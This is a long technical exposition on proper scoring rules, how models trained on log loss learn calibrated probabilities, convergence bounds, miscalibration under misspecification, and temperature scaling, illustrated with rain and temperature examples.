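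With more forecasts, one day's weather has less effect on the denominator. If the skill score covers ten days, and each of the other nine independently has a 0.3 probability of rain, the forecaster's best report for today is about 0.65. With 100 days it is 0.696. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the Brier skill score is asymptotically proper. Gneiting and Raftery reject a later claim that it is exactly proper, which rested on unjustified approximations.

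A weather service can avoid the problem by fixing the denominator in advance, for example at the reference forecast's average loss over past years. It can also subtract the reference forecast's score instead of dividing by it. Both methods are proper for any number of forecasts, because the weight on the forecaster's errors doesn't depend on today's weather.

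## How a model learns probabilities from single outcomes

A strictly proper score gives human forecasters a reason to report a belief they already hold, but a model in training has no belief to report. Each record in its training data lists the model's inputs for one day and whether it rained, coded as 1 or 0. Minimizing the logarithmic loss on these records can produce a forecast of 0.3, even though none of them contains a probability.

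### How labels of 0 and 1 produce 0.3

Most models that forecast a yes-or-no event first compute an unrestricted number z and turn it into a probability with the logistic function:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number z is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so z = 0 means p = 0.5. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which changes z in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. With y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for dry weather, the logarithmic loss is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − y)/[p(1 − p)], and p rises with z at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the slope of the loss with respect to z:

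p − y

A wet day therefore pushes z up in proportion to 1 − p, and a dry day pushes it down in proportion to p. If it rains on 30% of days, the average pushes are as follows.

| Forecast p | Upward push from wet days, 0.3(1 − p) | Downward push from dry days, 0.7p | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 up |
| **0.3** | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0** |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 down |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.60 down |

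If it rains on 30% of days, the upward pushes from wet days and the downward pushes from dry days cancel only at a forecast of 0.3, where 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.3. Dry days are more common, but at that forecast each wet day pushes more than twice as hard. The average slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 0.3 at every forecast p, the same as if every record were labeled 0.3 instead of 0 or 1.

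The balance holds only on average. With a step size of 0.1, a model that has reached 0.3 moves to about 0.315 after a wet day and to about 0.294 after a dry one. Its forecast keeps fluctuating around 0.3 unless the steps shrink over time or each step averages over many days.

The result also depends on the loss. Under the absolute error |y − p|, which is improper, the slope with respect to p has the same size on wet and dry days, so the more common dry days drive the forecast to zero. Under the Brier loss the forecast settles at 0.3, but the slope with respect to z is that of the logarithmic loss multiplied by 2p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when p is close to 0 or 1. If a model forecasts 0.999 and the day stays dry, the slope is 0.999 under the logarithmic loss and only 0.002 under the Brier loss, so training with the Brier loss takes much longer to correct a confident mistake.

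For more than two outcomes, a model usually computes a number zᵢ for each outcome i and converts these numbers to probabilities pᵢ with the softmax function, which divides each e^(zᵢ) by the sum of all of them. The slope of the logarithmic loss with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. As with two outcomes, each slope averages to zero when pᵢ equals the true probability of outcome i.

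### Situations that never recur

If the model sees the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity to several decimal places, each combination will probably occur only once in real records, with a single outcome, so nobody can count how often it rained under exactly those conditions.

A model can still learn from such records because it uses the same parameters for every day. Suppose it computes z = a + bx, where x is the air pressure in tens of millibars above 1,005. After a day with pressure x, a gradient step of size s changes the log-odds at any other pressure x′ by

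s(y − p)(1 + xx′)

Training on a wet day at 1,013.5 millibars (x = 0.85) raises the model's log-odds of rain at 1,014 millibars about as much as at 1,013.5, and slightly lowers them at 990. If the true log-odds are −x, the chance of rain at 1,013.5 millibars is about 30%, and the model can learn this chance from a few hundred days at other pressures.

How much a model uses the outcomes for some inputs to forecast others depends on which forecasting functions are available in training. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, describe two extremes. If the forecast has to be the same for every input, forecasting the overall frequency of each outcome gives the lowest training loss. If the model can give every input its own probability, and no input occurs twice, it can forecast 1 for each wet day in the records and 0 for each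 dry one. This reduces the training loss to zero, but the model has memorized the outcomes instead of learning their probabilities.

Sharing information across similar inputs works only if those inputs have similar probabilities, and data without repeated inputs cannot confirm this. In one hypothetical climate, every combination of weather readings gives a 30% chance of rain. In another, 30% of the combinations always bring rain and the rest never do, with no pattern to which is which. If no combination occurs twice, the records from the two climates look the same, though the correct forecast is always 0.3 in the first and either 0 or 1 in the second. Repeated combinations would distinguish the climates, because two days with identical readings would have the same weather 58% of the time in the first and every time in the second.

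Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how many repeated inputs are needed for a useful confidence interval around the true conditional probability, if the interval must be valid for any data distribution. Let n be the number of records and M the number of distinct inputs that account for most cases. The interval's width can shrink toward zero only if M is much smaller than n², and the smallest possible width is then proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). The condition involves n² because n records contain about n²/(2M) pairs with the same input. With 1,000 records and a million equally likely inputs, the expected number of pairs is one half. With 10,000 inputs it is 50, which is enough to learn something even though about 90% of the inputs never appear in the data.

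When inputs never repeat, as with continuous measurements, *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) gives a lower limit on the interval width that does not depend on the sample size. These results limit what anyone can guarantee without assumptions, but a model may still have the right probabilities. The guarantee becomes possible if someone knows in advance how smoothly the probability varies with the input. Lee and Barber note that this knowledge cannot come from the data, because no method achieves the same interval widths when the smoothness is unknown.

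### The best forecast for every input

With different inputs, the forecast becomes a function p(x), and q(x) is the true conditional distribution of the outcome given the input x. The model's score is averaged over all inputs. A theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel shows that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when, in every such problem, the average score is best only if p(x) = q(x) for almost every x, meaning for all inputs except a set with probability zero. Under such a rule, a model therefore cannot achieve the best average by forecasting badly for some inputs in order to do better on others.

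The proof takes the average in two stages. Among cases with the same input x, the average score is S(p(x), q(x)), which is highest when p(x) = q(x). The overall average weights these scores by how often each input occurs. A function that equals q(x) everywhere gets the best score at each input and therefore the best average. Any other function scores lower wherever it differs from q(x), so its average is lower if those inputs have positive probability.

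Conversely, a rule that is not strictly proper fails even when every case has the same input, because the claim then reduces to the definition of strict propriety. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that strictly proper rules are, in a certain sense, the only losses that can consistently estimate conditional distributions. They compare this with squared error, which does the same for conditional means.

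For the logarithmic loss, the loss at each input is the entropy of q(x) plus the KL divergence of the forecast from q(x). Averaging over inputs gives

average loss = average entropy + average KL divergence

For the forecaster with the barometer, the entropy is 0.325 nats on the 20% of days with a 0.9 chance of rain and 0.423 on the rest. The average, 0.403, is that forecaster's whole loss, and no forecast based on the barometer can have a lower expected loss. A model that ignores the reading and always says 0.3 has an average KL divergence of 0.208, which raises its loss to 0.611.

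### The same forecast measured against different information

The true probability depends on the model's inputs, so the 0.208 is an error only for a model that receives the barometer reading. For a model with no inputs, the whole 0.611 is entropy. The same applies to the imaginary climate in which 30% of the combinations always bring rain. If the model receives only heavily rounded readings, each covering many combinations, the true probability given those readings is close to 0.3.

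In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) call a forecast ideal if it equals the conditional distribution given the forecaster's information. They show that under a strictly proper rule, an ideal forecast based on more information has a strictly better expected score, unless the extra information leaves the conditional distribution unchanged. For example, adding the phase of the moon to a barometer reading would not improve an ideal rain forecast if, among days with the same reading, rain is equally likely at every phase.

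One of their examples shows why the score has to cover the whole distribution. Suppose a coin flip decides whether tomorrow's financial loss comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or from one with mean −2.33 and standard deviation 2. Either way, there is a 1% chance that the loss exceeds 2.33. Seeing how the coin landed therefore doesn't help someone who reports only this threshold, a common measure of financial risk, but it improves the expected score of someone who forecasts the whole distribution under a strictly proper rule.

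These results concern ideal forecasts. A model trained on limited data can get worse when given more inputs, because it has more to estimate. To test real forecasts for the value of extra information, Holzmann and Eulert have to assume that estimation errors have a negligible effect on the scores, which they call a rather strong assumption.

### What a finite sample has to provide

The theorem is about an average over all the cases that could arise, while training uses only n recorded ones. Let L(p) be the expected logarithmic loss of a forecasting function p on a new case, and Lₙ(p) its average loss on the records. If p̂ is the function that training produces, its excess loss splits into three parts:

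L(p̂) − L(q) = [L(p̂) − Lₙ(p̂)] + [Lₙ(p̂) − Lₙ(q)] + [Lₙ(q) − L(q)]

The left-hand side is the average KL divergence, so p̂ approaches the true conditional distribution if the sum on the right goes to zero. Each condition for convergence either controls one term in that sum or determines what the left-hand side means.

The middle part is the training loss of p̂ minus that of q. It is zero or negative if training finds the function with the lowest training loss and q is among the functions it can choose from, a condition called realizability. Without realizability, training can at best reach the closest available approximation. Neural networks typically don't reach the lowest training loss because their loss surface has many local minima. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber therefore measure how far the training loss ends up above the minimum and add this gap to their bound. The gap depends only on the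 loss, so any parameters that bring the loss close enough to the minimum are sufficient.

The last part is the difference between the average loss of one fixed function, q, and its expected value. By the law of large numbers, this difference goes to zero as the number of recorded outcomes grows, provided that those outcomes are representative of the ones to forecast. If a rain gauge misses drizzle, the model learns the probability that the gauge records rain.

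The first part is harder to control, because training chose p̂ for its low loss on these particular records. Suppose every day has an even chance of rain, and each of 1,024 candidate functions assigns a probability of 0.9 to either rain or dry weather on each of ten days, in a different pattern. There are 1,024 possible patterns, so one candidate favors the right outcome on all ten days. Its training loss is 0.105, far below the 0.693 of the correct forecast, 0.5. On new days its expected loss is 1.204. With 1,000 days and the same number of candidates, each with a random pattern, even the best candidate would typically favor the right outcome on only about 550 days. Its training loss would be about 1.09, well above the 0.693 of the correct forecast.

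A model class with more capacity therefore needs more training data. The capacity of a finite class is the logarithm of the number of functions in it. For an infinite class, the count is instead the number of functions needed for every member of the class to be close to one of them. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's bound includes a capacity term proportional to the logarithm of this count, divided by n. For 1,024 functions, the logarithm is 6.93, so dividing by n gives 0.69 for ten days of data and 0.007 for 1,000 days.

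The logarithm alone can also make the average loss infinite. If the chance of rain is 0.3, there is a 2.8% chance that ten recorded days are all dry. A model that forecasts the observed frequency then gives rain a probability of zero, so its expected loss on the next day is infinite. The average of the expected loss over all possible records is therefore infinite too. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber prove that this can happen with fair coin tosses and functions as simple as a single step, however large n is. One remedy is to keep all forecasts above some small number e^(−B). Another is to judge the model by a truncated KL divergence, which caps the logarithm of the ratio between true and forecast probability at B. The bound grows in proportion to B, so letting B increase with ln n adds only one more logarithmic factor.

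The final condition is that the data cover the inputs that matter. Average KL divergence weights each input by how often it occurs in the data. If the average is 0.002 nats and tropical storms account for 1% of days, the divergence on those days could average as much as 0.2 nats. The average loss does not constrain the forecast for inputs that never occur.

### Consistency and speed

When these conditions hold and the forecasts come from a statistical model with a fixed number of parameters, a classical result is that maximum likelihood is consistent, meaning its estimates converge to the true parameter values as the sample grows. Gneiting and Raftery point out that Abraham Wald's 1949 proof relies heavily on the strict propriety of the logarithmic score. Any wrong parameter value that changes the distribution has a lower expected score than the true one, by the KL divergence. In a large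 enough sample, its average score is lower too. Wald extended this to all parameter values outside a small neighborhood of the true one at once, so the best-scoring value must lie inside that neighborhood. In 1969 Johann Pfanzagl proved similar results for a wider family of estimators, including those based on other strictly proper scores.

With a single rate to estimate, convergence is fast. The observed frequency of rain over n days has a variance of q(1 − q)/n. A small error in the forecast raises the expected loss by about (p − q)²/[2q(1 − q)], so the typical excess loss is about 1/(2n) for any q, ignoring the very small chance that the frequency is exactly 0 or 1. After 100 days, this is about 0.005 nats. In a regular model with d parameters, the typical excess loss is about d/(2n).

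Learning an unknown function of many inputs can be far slower. No fixed network contains every smooth function, so Bos and Schmidt-Hieber let the network grow with the sample. A larger network can approximate q more closely, but it also has more capacity and needs more data, and the best size balances the two errors. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the excess loss shrinks like

n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d))

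The number of input variables is d, and β measures the smoothness of q, roughly by how many derivatives it has. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the true probabilities come close to zero. At α = 1, the share of inputs with a true probability below t is at most proportional to t, while α = 0 places no restriction on that share.

| Number of inputs | Growth in data that halves the bound, α = 1 | Growth in data that halves the bound, α = 0 |
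|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 20 | 64 times | 2,048 times |

The table takes β = 2 and ignores logarithmic factors. Up to such factors, no method can improve on the rate for α = 1 without further assumptions. Real problems may be much easier if q has additional structure, for example if it combines several simple functions that each depend on only a few inputs.

Probabilities near zero slow the guaranteed convergence rate because the logarithmic loss depends on the ratio between the true and forecast probabilities. But probabilities close to 0 or 1 make the task easier for a classifier that only has to name the most likely outcome. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber also require most of the network's weights to be zero. *Nonparametric logistic regression with deep learning* (2024) drops this requirement and obtains convergence rates for fully connected networks. It measures error by the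 Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and stays finite when a forecast is zero.

### From excess loss to errors in probability

An excess loss of 0.02 nats says little to someone who wants to know how far the probabilities are off. Pinsker's inequality converts one into the other. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and for a yes-or-no forecast it is simply |p − q|. According to Pinsker's inequality,

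total variation ≤ √(KL divergence/2)

If the average KL divergence over inputs is 0.02, the average squared distance is at most 0.01, and the average distance is at most the square root of that, 0.1. Some inputs may have larger distances, but the distance can exceed 0.3 on at most about 11% of inputs, because 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.11.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for probabilities near 0.5. Forecasting 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.0204, and the inequality gives a minimum of 0.02. Near 0 or 1, the same divergence allows much less error. Forecasting 0.11 when the truth is 0.01 has a KL divergence of 0.081. A small error does not guarantee a small KL divergence, because assigning zero probability to an event that can happen makes the divergence infinite, however small the error is.

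A model's excess loss can't be calculated from its loss on new data alone, because the entropy is unknown. Comparing the model with a better one that has the same inputs gives only a lower limit on the excess loss, but Pinsker's inequality needs an upper limit. That limit has to come from theory or from simulated data whose true distribution is known.

### Prediction without independence

The convergence results for neural networks assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution, but rainy days come in runs. A forecaster who averages over candidate models instead of choosing one has a guarantee for sequences that doesn't require independence, a large sample or optimization.

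Each candidate gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes, and the forecaster gives the candidates positive prior weights that add up to 1. The Bayesian mixture m is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. After each outcome, the forecaster multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the outcome, then divides by the probability the mixture gave to it. Suppose one candidate always gives rain a probability of 0.3, another always gives it 0.7, and both start with a weight of ½. The mixture's first forecast is 0.5. After one dry day, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the forecast falls to 0.42. After a second dry day, it falls to 0.36.

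Now suppose that one of the candidates, with prior weight w, is the true distribution q. The proof takes one line. The mixture is a sum of positive terms, one of which is w times q, so for any sequence of outcomes x₁…xₙ

m(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w·q(x₁…xₙ), and therefore −ln m(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln q(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/w)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the forecasts for each outcome given the earlier ones, so its negative logarithm is the total logarithmic loss. A mixture that gives the true distribution weight w assigns every sequence at least w times its true probability. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true distribution from the start by at most ln(1/w). Averaged over sequences, this excess is the sum of the expected KL divergences for each outcome, so that sum is also at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence continues.

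If w = 1/1024, as with 1,024 equally weighted candidates, the limit is 6.93 nats. Over a million days, it averages less than 0.00001 nats per day. By Pinsker's inequality, a forecast error of more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 nats to that day's expected loss, so the expected number of days with such an error is below 347 over all time. The bound does not restrict when those days occur, so they could come late, for example if two candidates agree for years and then diverge.

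Ray Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind for binary sequences in 1978, and Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives it for any finite set of outcomes. If the true distribution is not among the candidates but one of them stays within a total KL divergence of c from it, the bound rises by c.

A smooth prior over a continuous parameter gives every single value zero weight. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, shows that for d such parameters the total excess grows like (d/2) ln n under mild conditions. This agrees with the typical excess of d/(2n) after n observations, since the sum of d/(2t) over the days t from 1 to n is about (d/2) ln n. The total has no upper limit, but the average per day still goes to zero.

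If the chance of rain is constant but unknown, and all values are equally likely beforehand, the mixture follows Laplace's rule and gives rain a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k wet days out of n. If the first ten days are all dry, it forecasts 1/12 instead of the zero that maximum likelihood would give, so the infinite penalty never arises. If the true chance is 0.3, Hutter's formula gives a total excess of about 4.5 nats over 10,000 days.

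Solomonoff's own set of candidates was far larger. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a mixture that requires only that the data come from some computable probability distribution. A distribution whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of 2^(−K), so if the data come from that distribution, the total excess loss is at most K ln 2 nats. This bound is the 6.93 nats above for a 10-bit program and about 6,900 nats for a 10,000-bit program. No computer can calculate these weights exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. The result proves that learning to predict is possible under very weak assumptions but doesn't provide a usable method.

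### Predictions without parameters or causes

In all of these results, the forecast converges. Hutter remarks that the aim in prediction is to forecast the next symbol well, which doesn't require identifying the true environment. If two candidates always give the same probabilities, no amount of data can distinguish them, and the forecaster can predict just as well without knowing which is true.

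A model's parameters may be undetermined even when its forecasts are perfect. If z = (a + b)x, then a = 2 and b = −3 give the same forecasts as a = −1 and b = 0, so the data determine only the sum. Neural networks have many equivalent sets of parameters, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output. Maximum likelihood can therefore estimate parameters consistently only if different parameter values give different distributions.

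A parameter can also lose its usual interpretation. In *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, Procházka (2026) studies networks that assign a probability distribution to the weights of their last layer. In Bayesian training, the spread of this distribution represents uncertainty about the weights, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Training directly on the logarithmic score can give better forecasts when the model assumes the wrong amount of scatter in the outcomes, but the spread then represents that scatter instead of uncertainty about the weights.

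A model can learn correct probabilities without learning what causes the outcome. A model with access to the barometer learns that the chance of rain is 0.9 when the reading is low, which is correct for anyone who reads the instrument. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of rain does not change. Minimizing logarithmic loss on ordinary records does not teach the model to distinguish the two situations, because the records contain no days on which anyone touched the needle.

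## What training yields when the model cannot represent the truth

If a model cannot represent the true conditional distribution, no amount of training data will recover it. Minimizing cross entropy instead yields the function, among those the model can represent, with the smallest average KL divergence from the true distribution. That function can be badly calibrated, even if the model can also represent a calibrated one.

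### The closest available forecast

Statisticians call the function with the smallest average KL divergence the KL projection of the truth onto the class. It has the lowest expected cross entropy too, because expected cross entropy is the average KL divergence plus the entropy of the truth, which is the same for every function. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the Bayesian posterior concentrates on this projection when the model is wrong, and Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood converges to it under regularity conditions.

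Suppose the noon temperature at a coastal station depends on the wind. On half the days it is normally distributed around 0 degrees and on the other half around 10, each time with a standard deviation of 1. A model has no wind data and can only forecast a single normal distribution. It gets the best expected logarithmic score by matching the overall mean, 5, and variance, 1 + 25 = 26, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.1. The model then assigns a probability of 16% to temperatures between 4 and 6 degrees, though they occur on about 3 days in 100,000. A narrower curve would have a worse expected score because it would give too little density to temperatures near 0 and 10.

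Training on another strictly proper rule can yield a different member of the class, because that rule has a different divergence. Under the CRPS, the best normal forecast for this imaginary station has a standard deviation of about 6.0. If the class had contained the true two-peaked distribution, that distribution would have been best under both rules. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) call it well known that training on the CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood. At this station it gives a wider one, so the direction of the difference depends on how the model is wrong.

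### Logistic regression can be miscalibrated

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with a single input x and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1, and in class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression forecasts

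p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

This curve is smooth, so it cannot follow the two jumps. By symmetry, the best a is zero. The slope of the logarithmic loss with respect to b is the average of (p − y)x, which is zero at b ≈ 1.45. Fitting the same curve with the Brier loss gives b ≈ 1.15.

| x | True probability of class 1 | Forecast fitted with log loss | Forecast fitted with Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
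| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Neither curve is calibrated. When the first curve forecasts 0.67, only half of the cases belong to class 1, and when it forecasts 0.95, all of them do. The Brier fit is closer to the truth in the middle and further from it at the edges, because the Brier score puts relatively less weight on decisions with thresholds near 0 and 1.

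Setting b = 0 gives the constant forecast 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because the two classes are equally common. But its expected logarithmic loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the curve, so training moves away from the calibrated forecast. The true probabilities would have a loss of 0.347.

Błasiok and colleagues point out that logistic regression is not well calibrated in general, although the scikit-learn user guide describes it as well calibrated by default because it optimizes the logarithmic loss directly. The fit guarantees only the weaker conditions that the average forecast equals the overall frequency of class 1 and that the errors p − y are uncorrelated with x. Both conditions hold in the example, although the forecasts are wrong at almost every x.

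### Calibration as a loss that no relabeling can lower

Błasiok and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a trained model is calibrated. It uses relabeling, which replaces every forecast of v with a number κ(v) that depends only on v. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its forecasts lowers its expected loss.

If a forecast is calibrated, the event occurs with frequency v among the cases that receive the forecast v. By strict propriety, v then has a lower expected loss on these cases than any other value. This holds for every v, so no relabeling of the forecast values can lower the average loss.

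If the forecast is not calibrated, c(v) differs from v with positive probability. Replacing v with c(v) lowers the expected loss in those cases and changes nothing elsewhere, so the average loss falls.

The fitted logistic curve fails this test. Replacing every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every lower one with 0 and every higher one with 1 gives the true probabilities. Gradient descent cannot find this improvement because no choice of a and b produces the relabeled function. At the fitted values, the slope of the loss is already zero with respect to both a and b.

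A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf one probability. We can set these probabilities to any values without changing the groups, so a tree whose probabilities minimize a strictly proper loss is calibrated, however crude its groups are.

### A version for forecasts that are nearly calibrated

A neural network cannot easily produce a relabeling κ that jumps sharply between nearby forecasts. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only relabelings of the form κ(v) = v + η(v), where the adjustments η at any two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such a relabeling can achieve.

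They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error. This is the largest value that the average of (y − p)η(p) can take when η changes no faster than its argument and stays between −1 and 1. If forecasts near 0.8 are too high and those near 0.3 too low, for example, an η that is negative near 0.8 and positive near 0.3 gives a positive average. The two quantities are related by

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

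The proof expands a square. Adding η(p) to the forecast changes the squared error from (y − p)² to (y − p)² − 2(y − p)η(p) + η(p)², so the expected loss falls by

2 × average of (y − p)η(p) − average of η(p)²

The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error and the second only reduces the gain, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, choose an η and let β be the average of (y − p)η(p). Adding βη(p) to the forecast lowers the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β². If an adjusted forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end of the range lowers the loss further.

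The gap can be much smaller than the smooth calibration error, or larger than it. If a forecaster always gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads, the smooth calibration error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, the square of the error. In another case, half of the forecasts are 0.4, for an event that never happens, and half are 0.6, for one that always does. The best permitted relabeling moves them only to 0.3 and 0.7, because a relabeling that moved them to 0 and 1 would be too steep. The gap is then 0.07, while the smooth calibration error is 0.04.

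For cross entropy, the theorem adjusts the log-odds z, by at most 4, instead of the probability. If it adjusted the probability, the gap could be very large even when the calibration error is modest. For example, a forecast of one in a billion for an event with a 10% chance is off by only 0.1, but correcting it lowers the expected logarithmic loss by about 1.7 nats, and this saving grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. When the log-odds are adjusted instead, a gap of at most 0.02 nats guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.1.

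Unlike the bound from Pinsker's inequality, this guarantee doesn't require knowing the entropy. The gap compares the model only with relabeled versions of itself, so anyone with fresh data can estimate it by fitting a relabeling.

### Why large networks may be calibrated

A relabeling maps one number to another, and a network can compute a smooth relabeling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain how a large network could be calibrated while still far from the truth. For example, an image model may be unable to distinguish huskies from wolves but can still learn that half of the ambiguous animals are wolves.

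Błasiok and colleagues offer three versions of the explanation, and only one contains a proof. In the first, engineers would already have added a layer if that noticeably lowered the network's loss on new data, so the finished network has a small post-processing gap. In another, stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, would have found such a simple improvement before training ended. They call this conjecture informal and speculative.

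The proof concerns a method that minimizes the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. Suppose that the model class contains every permitted relabeling of its members and that relabeling adds at most 1 to the complexity. If a relabeling lowered the loss by more than λ, the relabeled model would have a lower total, so the original model would not be the minimizer. The gap, which is the most that a relabeling can lower the loss, is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. With λ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1.

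Applying this result to actual networks requires assuming that gradient descent behaves as if it minimizes a penalized loss of this kind. Many researchers find that plausible, but nobody has identified the penalty. The analysis also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and it treats the loss as an expectation over all possible cases instead of an average over training records.

### Calibrated but far from the truth

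The split of the Brier loss into calibration error, resolution and base-rate variance has a counterpart for every proper score. Again let c be the frequency of each outcome among the cases with a given forecast p. By the definition of the divergence d,

average loss = average of d(p, c) + average entropy of c

The expected loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. For the logarithmic loss, the calibration error is a KL divergence. The refinement error is small when the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Frederick Sanders derived this split for the Brier score in 1963. In 1973 Allan Murphy divided the refinement error into the base-rate variance minus the resolution, and Jochen Bröcker later extended the results to all proper scores in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

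*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) connects this split with relabeling, for any number of classes. The calibration error is the loss that the best relabeling removes, and the refinement error is the loss that remains. The refinement error is the sum of the entropy of the true conditional distribution and the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ.

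The table shows the split for the example with two uniform distributions. It adds a forecast that uses only the sign of x, giving class 1 a probability of 0.25 when x is negative and 0.75 when x is positive.

| Forecast | Average log loss | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 or 0.75, by the sign of x | 0.562 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.347 |
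| Logistic curve | 0.424 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.347 |
| True probabilities | 0.347 | 0 | 0 | 0.347 |

The average KL divergence from the truth is the calibration error plus the grouping loss, though the figures may not add up exactly because of rounding. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but furthest from the truth, since it gives every case a probability of 0.5 and the class is certain in half of them. The logistic curve is the only miscalibrated forecast in the table, but its divergence is less than a quarter of the constant forecast's. It has no grouping loss because it gives every x a different forecast, so relabeling can recover the true probabilities from it. Relabeling cannot do this for the constant forecast, which gives every case the same label.

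Training on a proper score minimizes the sum of calibration error and grouping loss, so it can leave some calibration error if doing so reduces grouping loss by more. Wessel and colleagues found that this matters when forecasting wind speeds in the United Kingdom. They trained simple parametric models, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and generative models that produce samples. None of them, including the more flexible ones, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for miscalibration at high wind speeds made these forecasts more reliable but worsened the calibration of forecasts for ordinary winds. Average scores also don't reliably show how well a model forecasts extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, two distributions can have an arbitrarily small divergence and still differ in how quickly the probability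 of extreme values falls off.

### Memorized data and overconfidence

Logistic regression fails in the example because its class contains too few functions. A large network can fail because its class contains so many that it can fit every training record. Suppose a network favors the right outcome on all its training records and on 90% of new cases, always with log-odds of m. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) when it is right and m higher when it is wrong. Multiplying all its log-odds by a number above 1 lowers the training loss without changing which outcomes it favors.

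| Log-odds m | Forecast for the favored outcome | Loss on training records | Loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The training loss keeps falling as the forecasts approach certainty, so it has no minimum at any finite m. On new cases the best forecast is 0.9, at m = 2.2. Training beyond that point makes the network overconfident, although it is still right on 90% of new cases. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) describes the limit for networks that memorize incorrect labels. In that limit, their confidence is 1 everywhere, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy equals the error rate.

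*Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) uses a simulator to generate fresh data throughout training, so the classifier has no fixed dataset to memorize. This reduces the problem, but the classifier still needs recalibration afterward.

### What happened with image classifiers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this kind of overconfidence widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They grouped test cases by the network's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its predicted class, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. This average is called the expected calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it was 4.9% for a five-layer network of a 1990s design and 16.5% for a much more accurate 110-layer network.

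Their training curves partly match the table. Late in training, the logarithmic loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network was classifying more accurately even as its probabilities got worse, so an engineer who cared mainly about accuracy had good reason to continue training. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, and so were those with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused the overconfidence.

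Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every input to the softmax function by one constant T. Engineers choose the T with the lowest logarithmic loss on data outside the training set. In the table, T = 1.82 would turn log-odds of 4 into 2.2 and the forecast of 0.982 into 0.9. Scaling doesn't change which class gets the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 parameters for the 100 classes, raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 images used to choose those parameters.

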